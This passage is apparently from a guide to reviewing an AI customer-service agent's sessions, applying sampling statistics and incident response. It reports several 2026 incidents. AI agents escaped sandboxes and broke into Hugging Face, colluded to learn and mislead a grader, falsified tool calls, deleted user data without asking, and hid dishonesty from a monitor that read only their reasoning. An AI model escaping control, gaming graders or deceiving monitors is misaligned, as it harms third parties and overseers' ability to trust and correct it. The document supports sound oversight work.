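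Replaying an agent's work is harder, because rerunning a refund would pay the customer twice. OpenAI had another language model simulate the tools, with access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time and a database of past tool responses. With this material, a judge could barely tell simulated sessions from real ones. The shop has fewer tools, so it could build copies that record each refund without sending it, and connect them to a copy of the order database from the day of the session. Both versions would start from the customer's last message, because nobody knows how the customer would have replied to a different answer.

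The shop should rerun the old version too, instead of comparing the new version with the original records, so that any flaw in the simulation affects both versions. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.6, restarting it and GPT-5.5 from the same points in staff coding sessions. GPT-5.6 Sol more often took actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Monitoring of real staff use showed a similar increase. OpenAI judged the rate still low, released the model and advised people to supervise it on long coding tasks, but users still lost files. The shop should write down how large an increase would stop a release before it sees any results.

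### Reading the differences

Suppose the shop reruns 2,000 old tasks. Software compares the tool calls and the final state of the database, while a language model checks whether the two replies promise the customer the same thing. The versions match on 1,880 tasks, leaving 120 pairs for people to read. At 15 minutes a pair, that takes 30 hours, or three-quarters of a week's budget.

If the update has raised the problem rate from 0.5% to 1.5%, about 20 of those pairs contain a new problem, and reviewers who catch half of the problems should notice ten. They will probably catch more than half, since one pair in six has something to find. Reviewers shouldn't know which version is which. They might find ten problems that occur only in the new version and one that occurs only in the old. If the versions were equally safe, a split that uneven would happen about 1% of the time.

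Some differences don't come from the update, because a language model can act differently each time it runs. The shop can measure this by running the old version twice. If those two runs differ almost as often as the old and new versions do, the update has probably changed little, and reviewers can read a sample of the pairs.

Old tasks can't test a new tool properly, since no customer has yet asked for what it does. For the gift-card tool, the shop should write some tasks by hand, including a few attempts at fraud, and read the first 50 live sessions in which the agent uses it. Reviewers should also read the sessions that the automatic monitor flags in the 5% release. But a new model can make that monitor less reliable. OpenAI found that a monitor that read only the model's reasoning missed more cases in some tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, such as impossible coding tasks. The dishonesty became clear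 only in the final answer, which the monitor couldn't see. The shop therefore shouldn't treat a drop in flags after a model change as a good sign until it has run seeded cases through the monitor again.

Reviewers should be able to delay a release because something seems wrong, even if they can't yet say what. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI committed to blocking launches for this kind of reason even when the metrics look good.

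### A running total for changes nobody announced

None of this helps if the shop doesn't know that something has changed. To find out, it needs an alarm on something it can count every day, such as complaints about refunds. One bad day may be chance, but several slightly bad days in a row are more suspicious. The cumulative sum (CUSUM), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the daily deviations from normal, so a run of small ones can set off the alarm.

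Suppose the shop normally gets ten complaints a day and wants to know quickly if the average rises to 16. It takes the midpoint, 13, and updates a running total each evening:

**new total = old total + today's complaints − 13, or 0 if the result is negative**

On normal days the total stays near zero. After a lasting rise to 16, the total climbs by about three a day. The shop raises an alarm when it reaches 12. In this example, the supplier changes the model without notice the night before day 5.

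| Day | Complaints | Complaints minus 13 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | −4 | 0 |
| 3 | 14 | +1 | 1 |
| 4 | 10 | −3 | 0 |
| 5 | 17 | +4 | 4 |
| 6 | 15 | +2 | 6 |
| 7 | 18 | +5 | 11 |
| 8 | 14 | +1 | 12: alarm |

A single day's count is weak evidence of a change, because even at the normal average, chance alone produces a day with 18 or more complaints about once in ten weeks. If complaints arrive independently, the alarm will give less than one false alarm a year on average. A lower threshold would catch changes sooner but cause more false alarms.

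The alarm shows that something has changed, but not what. A late delivery van or a holiday rush could also set it off. Someone should read that week's complaints and the sessions that led to them, then check the version numbers in the records. To catch a change that affects only some customers, as happened with Claude Code, the shop could keep separate totals for refunds, deliveries and account changes, though each extra total would add false alarms.

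Customers don't complain about harm they can't see, such as a leaked address. The shop's random readings could reveal it, but they find too few problems to raise an alarm quickly. A better supplement is to run the same 200 old tasks through the live agent's software every night, using the harmless copies of its tools. If the agent suddenly handles many of them differently, someone has probably changed something. The nightly run takes no reviewer time until such a change appears.

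### Frequent small updates

If the shop makes five small updates a week and reviewers read 30 pairs for each, they spend 37.5 of their 40 hours on updates. Combining the updates into one weekly release cuts this to 7.5 hours. It also lets reviewers test the changes together, which matters because the GPT-4o changes had looked fine one at a time.

The drawback is that when a group fails, nobody knows which change is responsible. Software can identify it by rerunning the tasks with some of the changes removed, much as xAI and Anthropic removed lines from their instructions. If one of eight changes is at fault, removing half of the remaining candidates each time identifies it in three rounds. The search takes longer if two changes cause harm only in combination. Updates that score 5 or more should go out separately, and so should urgent repairs, which can't wait for the weekly release.

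Small changes can also add up, even if none of them looks serious. If each weekly release raises the problem rate by 0.05 percentage points, comparing it with the previous week's release won't reveal the increase, but after 20 weeks the rate will have risen by one percentage point. The shop should therefore compare each release with both the previous week's and the last version that had a full review. It could also tally the points from small updates and carry out another full review when they reach ten.

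If the reviewers still can't keep up, the shop should make fewer updates. Google sets an "error budget", the amount of failure it will accept from a service, and may stop new releases for the rest of the quarter once a service has used it up. The shop could likewise hold the next group of changes once reviewers have used up the reading hours set aside for updates.

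## Reviewing after incidents

Suppose a customer writes to the shop that her $90 refund never arrived, and the record shows that the agent sent it to a stranger who had typed in her order number. The refund tool didn't check whose order it was. The shop has to stop further bad refunds, find the ones already sent, and read more sessions for a while in case something else is wrong. These jobs need different people and end at different times.

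| Job | Who does it | Cost | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contain the harm | Person on duty | 21 staff hours a day to handle refunds by hand | The repaired agent handles the failed session, and others like it, correctly in a rerun |
| Search past records | An engineer, then payments staff | About 17 hours | The search has reached the update that introduced the fault, and spot checks find no missed cases |
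| Read more sessions | Reviewers | 9 to 60 hours | Enough readings in a row are clean |

The costs assume that the agent issues 1,500 refunds a week and that an employee needs six minutes for each.

### Containing the harm

The person on duty should switch off the refund tool before anyone knows the cause, because a false alarm costs little. An hour without the tool costs the shop about $45 in staff time, half of what this customer lost.

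In July 2026, AISI's security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a cybersecurity test. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff began reading the agent's records within minutes and found that the agent had proposed malicious code to a real software project. They ended every run of the test within an hour of the alert. The project's maintainer had refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

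OpenAI took much longer to stop its own agents that summer. On June 27, an alert led staff to agents misusing a shared internal service during a cybersecurity test. According to OpenAI, the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. A week later the service broke down, and staff found that the agents had compromised it. The staff repaired the service and resumed testing on July 7. The agents were back on the internet the next day, and from July 11 to 13 they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On July 20, OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in.

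OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that one of its teams had seen an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. The leaders of the July response didn't know how significant this was. OpenAI had fixed the faults it knew about and restarted before it understood how far the behaviour went. A search of the May and June records might have shown that the agents would look for another way out.

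Under rules OpenAI has since adopted, described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a suspected breach of a critical security boundary alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The shop could adopt the same rule for its refund tool.

Longer pauses delay more work. OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and decided separately whether each halted workload could restart. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises, for several weeks. By the end of August it had resumed most of this training, without waiting for the manual reviews to finish. Reopening work in pieces lets the safe parts restart before the doubtful ones. The shop could first restore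 refunds for customers who have logged in, since it knows which orders are theirs.

Restarting should depend on a test result, not a date. On September 20, an OpenAI agent again gained internet access without permission, despite the company's August improvements. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI paused training until it had confirmed the repair and run more simulated attacks. The pause lasted until October 1, according to *Managing frontier AI risk*.

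Containment also has to cover every copy of the agent. OpenAI reported that all workloads using the family of models behind the break-in were shut down by July 23, but it then found another version and shut it down on July 29. The shop should check whether a test site or a sister company uses the same refund tool.

### Searching past records

An engineer can look for the refund fault without reading any sessions, by listing every refund where the customer in the chat didn't own the order. Suppose the agent has issued 12,000 refunds in the eight weeks the faulty tool has been live, and the search lists 60 of them. Some will be innocent, such as a husband returning a present his wife bought, so payments staff read all 60, which takes 12 hours.

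The shop should also test the search, which should find every case that customers have already complained about. Staff can then spot-check refunds that the search did not flag, which takes about a minute each because they are looking for one known fault. If 300 randomly chosen refunds are all sound, the rule of three puts the share of missed cases below 1%. That could still be almost 120 refunds, so if the shop needs more certainty, it should write a second search that uses a different method, such as comparing the names on the two accounts.

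The outside investigation of the July break-in shows how much a review's findings can depend on the search used to select records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI by two staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research. OpenAI first gave them about 285 agent records, chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. A simpler, broader search later produced 1,196, and the investigators significantly expanded and revised their report. To check that the larger set was complete, they drew 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked in it for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their records had written well over 95% of the messages.

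In all, the investigators had about 1,300 records and more than 70,000 messages and files. They used roughly $400,000 worth of AI processing (about $300 a record), which OpenAI provided free. Many records were so long that AI agents had to do most of the reading. Those agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the investigators didn't catch for some time. The investigators themselves at first mistook an agent's name, which kept appearing in the messages, for the name of a project phase.

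They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI searched its records and identified a condition that had encouraged this. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed came from those 198. AISI also found that a mistake in its instructions had led some agents to believe that they couldn't finish the task within its limits, although other agents misbehaved with correct instructions. These findings suggest that the shop could also search for sessions where a tool failed, or where the customer wanted something the agent had no proper way to provide.

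Reviewers also can't assume the records are accurate. METR estimates that over 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls the agents had falsified. The successful falsifications it found were all small experiments and easy to spot. The shop should store its session records where the agent can't change them.

Reviewing past activity can also reveal near misses. When Anthropic ran automatic monitors over its recent internal evaluations, it found set-up errors that models had made use of. None of these had compromised an outside system, and Anthropic found no case where a model had broken out of the company's own sandbox to reach outside resources. Someone at the shop should repair faults like these even if no customer has lost money.

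Large searches can take a long time. OpenAI expected its review to take months, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites*. By late September, it had disclosed dozens of incidents involving other organisations and more than 50 images from ChatGPT users that its models had posted online, according to Mills (2026) in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*. The growing total didn't show that the agents were getting worse because, as Kahn notes, until the September 20 escape OpenAI had reported no agent activity later than July 20. The shop should plot incidents by the day they happened, because a plot by discovery date will rise whenever someone searches harder.

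Few incidents are worth this much work. METR has proposed that AI companies log every incident and investigate only the most serious in depth, according to The Decoder. The shop could do the same and record, for each incident, when the fault arose and how someone found it.

### How far one incident should move the estimate

An incident is evidence that problems are more common than the shop thought. How much more common depends on how many sessions reviewers had already read without finding one. Suppose that before launch the shop guesses that one session in 200 does serious harm, and gives this guess the same weight as 200 readings. Bayes' rule then gives a simple formula:

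**estimated rate = (1 + serious problems found) ÷ (200 + sessions read)**

The rates here count only harm that reviewers would notice. At a detection rate of 0.5, the true rates are twice as high.

| Agent | Clean random readings before the incident | Estimate before | Estimate after | Rise in expected harmful sessions a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 50 | 0.40% | 0.80% | 40 |
| Long clean record | 4,800 | 0.02% | 0.04% | 2 |

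The estimate doubles in both cases, an increase of 40 harmful sessions a week for the new agent and two for the established one. A second incident would raise each estimate by about another 50%.

This calculation assumes that the agent hasn't changed, which is risky even for an agent with a long clean record. Suppose the shop updated it last week and thinks there is a 2% chance that the update introduced a defect that harms one session in 100. Without the defect, the agent harms one in 5,000. A harmful session is therefore 50 times as likely if the defect exists. The odds of a defect were 2 to 98 before the incident, and multiplying by 50 makes them 100 to 98, slightly better than even. The expected rate of harm is now about 0.5%, far above the 0.04% in the table.

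For the new agent, the same incident is much weaker evidence of a recent change. Its estimated incident rate was already 0.4%, so a defect that harms 1% of sessions would make the incident only 2.5 times as likely. The incident therefore raises the chance of a defect from 2% to 5%. A clean record makes an incident less likely, but if one happens, reviewers have more reason to look for a recent change.

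By the same reasoning, if reviewers read 300 random sessions from the established agent after the incident and all are clean, the chance of a defect falls from 50% to 5%. That takes 60 hours, or a week and a half of the shop's review budget. The shop can save most of this time if the incident shows what kind of session the defect affects. If a defect harms 100 sessions a week and all of them are refunds, it affects one refund session in 15. About 45 clean refund sessions then lower the chance of that defect just as far, and reading them takes nine hours.

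The formula applies to incidents that reviewers find by reading random sessions. The misdirected refund was instead reported in a complaint, which could have come from any of the agent's sessions, including the 98% that nobody reads. If it is the only such complaint in 24 weeks, the reported rate is one in 240,000 sessions, though other victims may not have noticed or complained. Counting it among the reviewers' findings from 4,800 sessions would greatly exaggerate the rate. The incident still shows how the failure happened, which is usually more useful than the change in the estimate.

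### Chance clusters and vivid cases

Incidents can bunch together by chance. If the shop has one serious incident a month on average, and they occur independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one month in the year will have three or more. After such a month, the manager will probably look for a cause and introduce a new safeguard. The following month will have one incident on average even if the safeguard does nothing, so the safeguard will seem to have cut incidents by two-thirds. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Rerunning the failed tasks with and without the safeguard is a fairer test than comparing the two months.

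Other clusters have a common cause, so counting each event separately exaggerates the evidence. AISI reviewed all 122 runs of its test, using automatic scans and expert reading, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them, or 8% of runs. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents reused accounts and files it had left behind, so the ten runs are much weaker evidence about how often such behaviour starts than ten unconnected runs would be. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely the behaviour is in other settings.

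A vivid incident can also draw reviewers away from more common harm. After newspapers report a leaked customer list, staff may spend weeks looking for leaks and miss refunds that the agent is sending to the wrong people. Reviewers who have just seen several examples of one problem also tend to look for that problem first, as the experiments with seeded letters showed.

The same danger applies to software. OpenAI improved its monitors using what it had learned from the July break-in, then reported that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is useful evidence that the monitors can recognise that kind of incident, but weak evidence that they would catch the next one. Anthropic had begun a company-wide security effort in April, but says it overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, where its July incidents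 occurred. After an incident, the shop should keep some of its reviewers on unrelated sessions.

### Dodge's continuous sampling plan

Factories have long used written rules to decide when inspectors should check more and when they can relax. Harold Dodge, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published one for continuous production lines in 1943. It has two settings, i and f, and works as follows:

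1. Inspect every item until i items in a row are free of defects.
2. Then inspect only a fraction f of items, chosen at random.
3. When an inspector finds a defect, go back to inspecting every item.

The inspection rate therefore follows the quality of the product without anyone having to estimate it. If p is the share of defective items, the long-run average is:

**share inspected = f ÷ [f + (1 − f) × (1 − p)ⁱ]**

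The term (1 − p)ⁱ is the chance that i items in a row are sound. The table uses i = 100 and f = 2%, the share of sessions the shop can read.

| Problem rate | Share inspected if reviewers miss nothing | Readings a week | Share inspected if they miss half | Readings a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3.3% | 330 | 2.6% | 260 |
| 1% | 5.3% | 530 | 3.3% | 330 |
| 2% | 13% | 1,330 | 5.3% | 530 |
| 5% | 78% | 7,750 | 20% | 2,040 |

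This plan keeps the long-run share of defective items leaving a factory line below about 2.1%, however bad production gets, if inspectors are perfect and replace each bad item they find. The guarantee is much weaker for the shop, because if reviewers miss half the problems, the agent looks better than it is and they end up reading less under the plan.

The shop also has too few reviewers to return to full inspection. The 2% sample already uses the whole budget of 200 readings, and each return would add at least 100 more. Keeping up with 60 sessions an hour would take 12 people reading at all hours. The usual four reviewers would need two and a half working days to read 100 sessions in a row, and the agent would handle about 3,600 more in that time. The agent's refunds also go out before anyone reviews them, whereas a factory can hold items back until an inspector has seen them.

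### The ISO 2859 switching rules

ISO 2859-1 is an international standard for inspecting goods that arrive in batches. The buyer sets a quality limit, inspects a sample from each batch and accepts the batch if the sample contains few enough defects. If the shop treats a week's 10,000 sessions as a batch and sets the limit at 1%, the standard's usual tables give a sample size of 200, which matches the review budget.

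| Level | Sessions read | The week passes with | When to change level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 200 | Up to 5 problem sessions | Tighten if 2 of any 5 consecutive weeks, or fewer, fail |
| Tightened | 200 | Up to 3 | Return to normal after 5 passes in a row |
| Reduced | 80 | A limit set for the smaller sample | Return to normal after one failure |

Inspection starts at the normal level. The shop may move to the reduced level after ten weeks in a row with no more than three problem sessions each, if production is steady. If five weeks fail under tightened inspection, the standard requires suspending the process until the supplier has improved its product. Tightening requires no extra reading here, because it lowers the number of permitted problems but keeps the sample the same size.

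These rules would react too slowly to an incident at the shop. If the problem rate rose to 2% and reviewers noticed half the problems, they would find two in an average week, and fewer than one week in 50 would fail. The true rate would have to reach nearly 6% before half the weeks failed. The standard's written conditions for relaxing checks are more useful, because people tend to add checks after a frightening incident and never remove them.

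### Adapting the factory rules to an agent

Both schemes assume that the process stays steady while inspectors sample it, so that one item is a fair guide to the next. An update to the agent on Wednesday can make Monday's clean reviews nearly irrelevant. A defect can also cause harm in only one kind of session, so 100 clean delivery sessions in a row would be no evidence about how the agent handles refunds.

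In their basic form, the schemes also count every defect equally, so at the shop a leaked customer file would count the same as a refund that is $2 short. And unlike factory parts, agents can react to inspection. METR found that the agents in the July incident had studied how an automatic grader might read their records and had tried to mislead it.

Human judgment can also weaken the rules. When Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April, it flagged more than 10% of those in use for faults such as broken tasks or rewards for cheating, and returned them to use only after repair. It also found that reviewers had wrongly dismissed some flags from automatic monitors as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training for longer. Anthropic is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. After an incident, the shop could require a second person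 to agree before anyone closes a serious flag.

Dodge's plan becomes practical if the shop applies it only to the kind of session that failed and reduces the number of those sessions. After repairing the refund tool, the shop could give the agent 20 randomly chosen refund requests a day while employees handle the rest. Reviewers spend four hours reading all 20 on the same day, so that the shop can still reverse a bad refund. Once 45 in a row are free of serious problems, which takes a little over two days at best, the agent gets the full volume back and reviewers return to their usual sample. Any serious problem restarts the count, and after two failed repairs, the shop removes the tool until someone has rebuilt it.

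## Choosing sessions by risk in routine running

Once the refund tool works again, the shop's reviewers go back to reading 200 sessions a week. With no recent update or incident to guide them, they need another way to choose which sessions to read. The problem rate is now 0.5%, or 50 of the week's 10,000 sessions, and reviewers still notice the problem in half of the problem sessions they read.

Financial auditors have a similar task. They can't check every invoice, so their professional standards describe how to combine what they know about a company with a sample of its records.

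### The audit risk model

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of US public companies. The PCAOB's *AS 1101* deals with the risk that an auditor approves accounts containing a material misstatement, which is an error or fraud large enough to matter to the people who rely on them. Inherent risk is how prone an item is to misstatement before the company applies any controls. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls fail to prevent or catch the misstatement, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it too. Auditors can combine them in a simple model:

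**audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk**

An auditor can only assess the first two risks, but can lower the third by checking more records. The riskier the account and the weaker the company's controls, the more the auditor has to check.

Suppose the shop will accept a 5% chance of missing a month in which 2% of refund sessions are problem sessions. It cautiously sets inherent risk at 100%. If its automatic checks would miss such a month half the time, control risk is 50%, and detection risk can be as high as 10%, because 1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

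The PCAOB's *AS 2315* divides detection risk further, between broad comparisons and checks of individual records. The shop could compare the month's refunds with the goods customers returned. If this comparison would miss the trouble 30% of the time, the reviewers can miss it 33% of the time.

| Automatic checks miss it | Comparison of totals misses it | Reviewers may miss it | Refund sessions to read that month |
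|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 5% | 300 |
| 50% | 100% | 10% | 230 |
| 50% | 30% | 33% | 110 |
| 30% | 30% | 55% | 60 |

The first three columns follow the PCAOB's illustration. The last column uses the calculation behind the rule of three, where each random reading has a 1% chance of revealing a problem (0.02 × 0.5). The PCAOB also gives 60 clean items as adequate evidence that an error rate is no higher than 5%. At a detection rate of 0.5, the shop would need 120 clean readings.

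The PCAOB offers the model as a planning aid, not a complete formula. Multiplying the risks gives too low a figure if the checks tend to miss the same problems, as with two readers of the same session. The shop also needs evidence before it sets control risk at 50%. Auditors have to test the company controls they want to rely on, and the shop can test its automatic checks with seeded cases.

### Grouping sessions and sampling by value

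Under *AS 2315*, auditors check every item for which they can't justify any sampling risk, such as one large enough to cause a material misstatement on its own. The shop could do the same with refunds above $1,000. If it has ten a week, reading all ten sessions takes two hours.

Auditors can then divide the remaining items into strata, or groups of similar items, which usually lets them reach the same certainty with a smaller sample. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), the Irish regulator's text of the international sampling standard, gives an example in which 20% of the items make up 90% of an account's value. An auditor who samples only those items can draw a conclusion about that 90%, but needs other evidence for the remaining 10%.

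The shop can also make a session's chance of selection proportional to the money involved. Auditors call this monetary unit sampling. Suppose the agent's 1,500 weekly refunds total $90,000 and reviewers have time for 30 of them:

1. Divide $90,000 by 30 to get an interval of $3,000.
2. List the refunds in any order and keep a running total of the dollars.
3. Pick a random starting point in the first $3,000, such as dollar 1,240.
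4. Read the refunds that contain dollars 1,240, 4,240, 7,240 and so on.

A $600 refund then has a 20% chance of selection and a $30 refund has a 1% chance. If 30 refunds were drawn at random instead, each would have a 2% chance. The order of the list must not follow a pattern that matches the interval.

This method is good at finding refunds that are too large, but it can't find a refund that the agent failed to issue, because that refund adds no dollars to the list. The PCAOB warns auditors about the same weakness. Auditors looking for missing items have to sample from records that would include them, such as shipping documents. The shop could start from the warehouse's list of returned goods and check that each customer got their money. A leaked address has no dollar value either, so the shop would have to assign one or put sessions involving personal data in a separate group.

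### Measuring problems and finding them

After forming the groups, the shop has to decide how many sessions to read in each. That depends on whether it wants to estimate how many problems there are or catch as many as it can.

Suppose the agent moves money or changes an account in 2,000 of its weekly sessions, and 40 of these (2%) are problem sessions. The other 8,000 sessions contain ten, or one in 800. Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who described it in 1934, gives the most precise estimate of the total for a fixed number of readings:

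**a group's share of readings is proportional to N × √(p × (1 − p))**

Here N is the number of sessions in the group and p is its problem rate. The square root is the standard deviation, which measures how much sessions in the group differ from one another. It is 0.14 in the high-risk group and about 0.035 in the other. Multiplying each standard deviation by its group's size gives 280 and 283, so the 200 readings split almost evenly.

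| Plan | High-risk sessions read | Other sessions read | Problems noticed a week | Typical error in the estimated weekly total, after 25 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to group size | 40 | 160 | 0.5 | 14 |
| Neyman allocation | 100 | 100 | 1.1 | 11 |
| High-risk sessions only | 200 | 0 | 2 | No estimate for the other 8,000 |

The shop will catch the most problems if it reads only high-risk sessions. But to estimate the total number of problems, it should take half its readings from a large group of sessions where reviewers will notice a problem about once every 16 weeks. Because that group is so large, a small error in its estimated problem rate causes a large error in the estimated total.

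If every session in some group were a problem session, reviewers trying to prevent harm would read that group first. Neyman allocation would give it almost no readings, because its standard deviation would be zero and there would be nothing left to learn about its rate.

The shop has to weight the results when it samples the groups at different rates. Suppose the 100 high-risk readings reveal one problem and the 100 low-risk readings reveal none. Reviewers read one in 20 high-risk sessions, so that problem represents 20, and they notice only half of the problems, which doubles the estimate to 40. Treating all 200 readings as a single random sample would give 100. Even the weighted estimate is unreliable for a single week, since one problem found in the low-risk group would add 160 to it.

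Neyman allocation also needs the problem rates that the shop is trying to measure. The shop can use rates from the launch readings. If these are wrong, the estimate will be less precise, but it won't be biased. A group whose sessions take four times as long to read should get half as many readings, relative to the other groups, as it would if reading times were equal.

### Reading what an automatic monitor flags

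When sessions are grouped by type, a high-risk session is 16 times as likely to contain a problem as one outside that group. An automatic monitor can find problem sessions more accurately because it examines what happened in each one. Suppose the shop's monitor flags 80% of problem sessions and wrongly flags 1% of sound ones. It then flags about 140 sessions a week, made up of 40 of the 50 problem sessions and about 100 of the 9,950 sound ones. Reviewers who read all 140 notice about 20 of the 40 problems. If they read 140 random sessions instead, they would notice an average of 0.35 problems a week, or roughly one every three weeks.

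The ratio between these two results has a simple form:

**advantage over random reading = share of problem sessions flagged ÷ share of all sessions flagged**

For this monitor, the ratio is 80% ÷ 1.4%, or about 57. Even a poor monitor that flagged 1% of all sessions and caught only 5% of the problems would be five times as good as chance. The formula gives no information about the problems a monitor never flags, which reviewers can find only by reading sessions chosen in some other way.

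The table shows the effect of a weaker monitor or rarer problems. When there are more than 200 flags, reviewers read a random sample of 200.

| Problem sessions a week | Monitor catches | False alarms | Flags | Share of flags that are real | Problems noticed | Noticed in as many random readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 1% | 140 | 29% | 20 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 40% | 1% | 120 | 17% | 10 | 0.30 |
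| 50 | 80% | 5% | 540 | 7% | 7.4 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 80% | 1% | 104 | 4% | 2 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 80% | 5% | 504 | 0.8% | 0.8 | 0.05 |

Halving the share of problems the monitor catches halves the number that reviewers notice. Raising false alarms from 1% to 5% reduces that number by more, because reviewers can no longer read every flagged session within the review budget. When problems are ten times rarer, almost all flags are false, but reading flagged sessions is still far better than reading sessions at random. The last rows are probably too optimistic, since the prevalence effect would make reviewers miss more than half of the problems in a queue where only one session in 25 or 125 has one.

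Some agents misbehave much more often than the shop's. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports that coding agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of 8,600 real sessions. If the shop had 200 problem sessions a week, its monitor would raise about 260 flags, and 62% of them would be correct. Reviewers could read only 200 of these and would notice about 62 problems. A shop in that position should repair or restrict its agent before working on how to rank sessions.

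Most monitors produce a score, and the team chooses the threshold at which a session is flagged. It should judge a lower threshold or a more sensitive monitor by the extra sessions added to the review queue. When Anthropic changed one of its monitors to reason before giving a verdict, the share of ordinary internal traffic it flagged rose from 0.3% to 1%. The share of bad sessions it caught rose from 70% to 93% in one test but fell from 90% to 87% in another.

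With the first pair of results, switching would raise the number of flags from 65 to 146 a week, and the shop's reviewers would notice about 23 problems instead of 17. Each of the 81 extra readings would have about a 7% chance of revealing a problem, compared with 0.25% for a random reading, so the change would be worthwhile. With the second pair, the reviewers would do the extra readings but notice slightly fewer problems. Before switching, the shop should try both monitors on examples of the harm it cares about.

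If reviewers don't have time for every flagged session, they should rank the sessions by expected loss instead of by the monitor's score alone. A session with a 40% chance of a wrong $20 discount has an expected loss of $8. One with a 5% chance of a wrong $900 refund has an expected loss of $45, so reviewers should open it first. The shop can estimate these chances by sorting past flags into score bands and recording what share of the flags in each band were real.

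### Filters at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's agents in April 2026 resembled stratified sampling. It covered a larger share of the traffic from software in which agents could take actions.

| Internal traffic | Share examined |
|---|---|
| Model's reasoning and replies, in the most common agent software | All |
| Actions and the conversation before them, in the same software | 25% |
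| Reasoning and replies elsewhere, with signs of tool use | 5% |
| Conversations and replies elsewhere, with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| Conversations and replies of any kind | An additional 0.02% |

The second monitor also examined everything the first one flagged. Sampling a quarter of actions covers more than a quarter of sessions, because most sessions contain many actions. If the monitor picks each action independently, it examines at least one action in 94% of sessions with ten actions, but in only 44% of sessions with two.

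These monitors flagged about 1% of the traffic they examined, still far more than people could read. For the monitor that read whole conversations, a second filter removed 95% of the flags. Software then summarised the rest and sent about 30 summaries a week to a researcher. Across both monitors, people read about 50 sessions a week. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about a later company report, the two lowest coverage rates and the number of sessions read each week hadn't changed by August. Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most other internal uses of its most advanced agents.

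OpenAI examines almost all of its internal coding agents' work. In March 2026 it reported monitoring tens of millions of sessions over five months, with about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity. That is fewer than one alert per 20,000 sessions and about 46 a week, close to the number people read at Anthropic. The similarity may reflect how much people can review more than how often the agents misbehave, because a company can set its alert threshold to fit the time it has. If the shop copied OpenAI's alert rate, its reviewers would get at most one alert every two weeks.

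Research on agents that might deliberately subvert their overseers also studies how to spend a fixed budget of trusted human review.

A second filter can discard real problems along with false alarms. Anthropic tested its own by adding five records of staged misbehaviour to a day's traffic, and the filter forwarded four of them. With only five cases, the true share of real problems it forwards could be anywhere from about 38% to 96%. Suppose the shop adds a filter that keeps 80% of the real flags and removes 95% of the false ones.

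| First monitor's false alarms | Flags without second filter | Problems noticed | Flags with second filter | Problems noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 140 | 20 | 37 | 16 |
| 5% | 540 | 7.4 | 57 | 16 |

If the first monitor raises many false alarms, the second filter more than doubles the number of problems that reviewers notice. If the flags already fit into the review budget, the filter makes reviewers miss four more problems a week. It also frees 103 readings, but reviewers would notice only 0.26 problems if they used these on random sessions. The shop should therefore add the filter only when its reviewers can't keep up with the flags.

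Filtering in stages also saves computing costs, because a cheap first scan can select what a more expensive model reads. After its security incidents, Anthropic searched its records for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and then had Claude review the 2% of records that contained them. The search found the four known incidents again, which is some evidence that the first scan wasn't discarding the cases it was meant to find.

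### How much review a reliability target needs

A manager may ask how much review it would take to make the agent's work 99.7% correct. Azevedo gives a formula for the share of output that people must check:

**share to review = (target − share the agent gets right) ÷ (share it gets wrong × d)**

The agent gets 99.5% of sessions right, and reviewers catch half of the problems in the sessions they read. To raise the rate to 99.7%, they would have to read 0.002 ÷ (0.005 × 0.5), or 80%, of sessions. That is 8,000 sessions a week, which would take 1,600 hours. Reading every session would raise the rate only to 99.75%.

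This calculation assumes that the sessions people read are no more likely to contain a problem than the rest. With the shop's monitor, reviewers notice the same 20 problems in 140 readings. If they can still correct all 20, that leaves 30 problem sessions in 10,000, which meets the 99.7% target with 28 hours of work. To reach 99.75%, they would have to notice 25 problems, either by catching 63% of the problems in flagged sessions instead of half, or by finding the other five in unflagged sessions, which would take about 2,000 readings a day for a week.

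Sometimes the agent is too unreliable at a job for review to be the right remedy. In Azevedo's mathematical model, the agent gets the most supervised work where it succeeds about three times in four, and less where it fails most of the time, because people would end up redoing the work. Similarly, under IAASA's standard, an auditor will normally not test a control that they expect to fail unacceptably often. If the agent gets most warranty disputes wrong, the shop should give them back to its staff.

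### Where harm is highest and where review changes most

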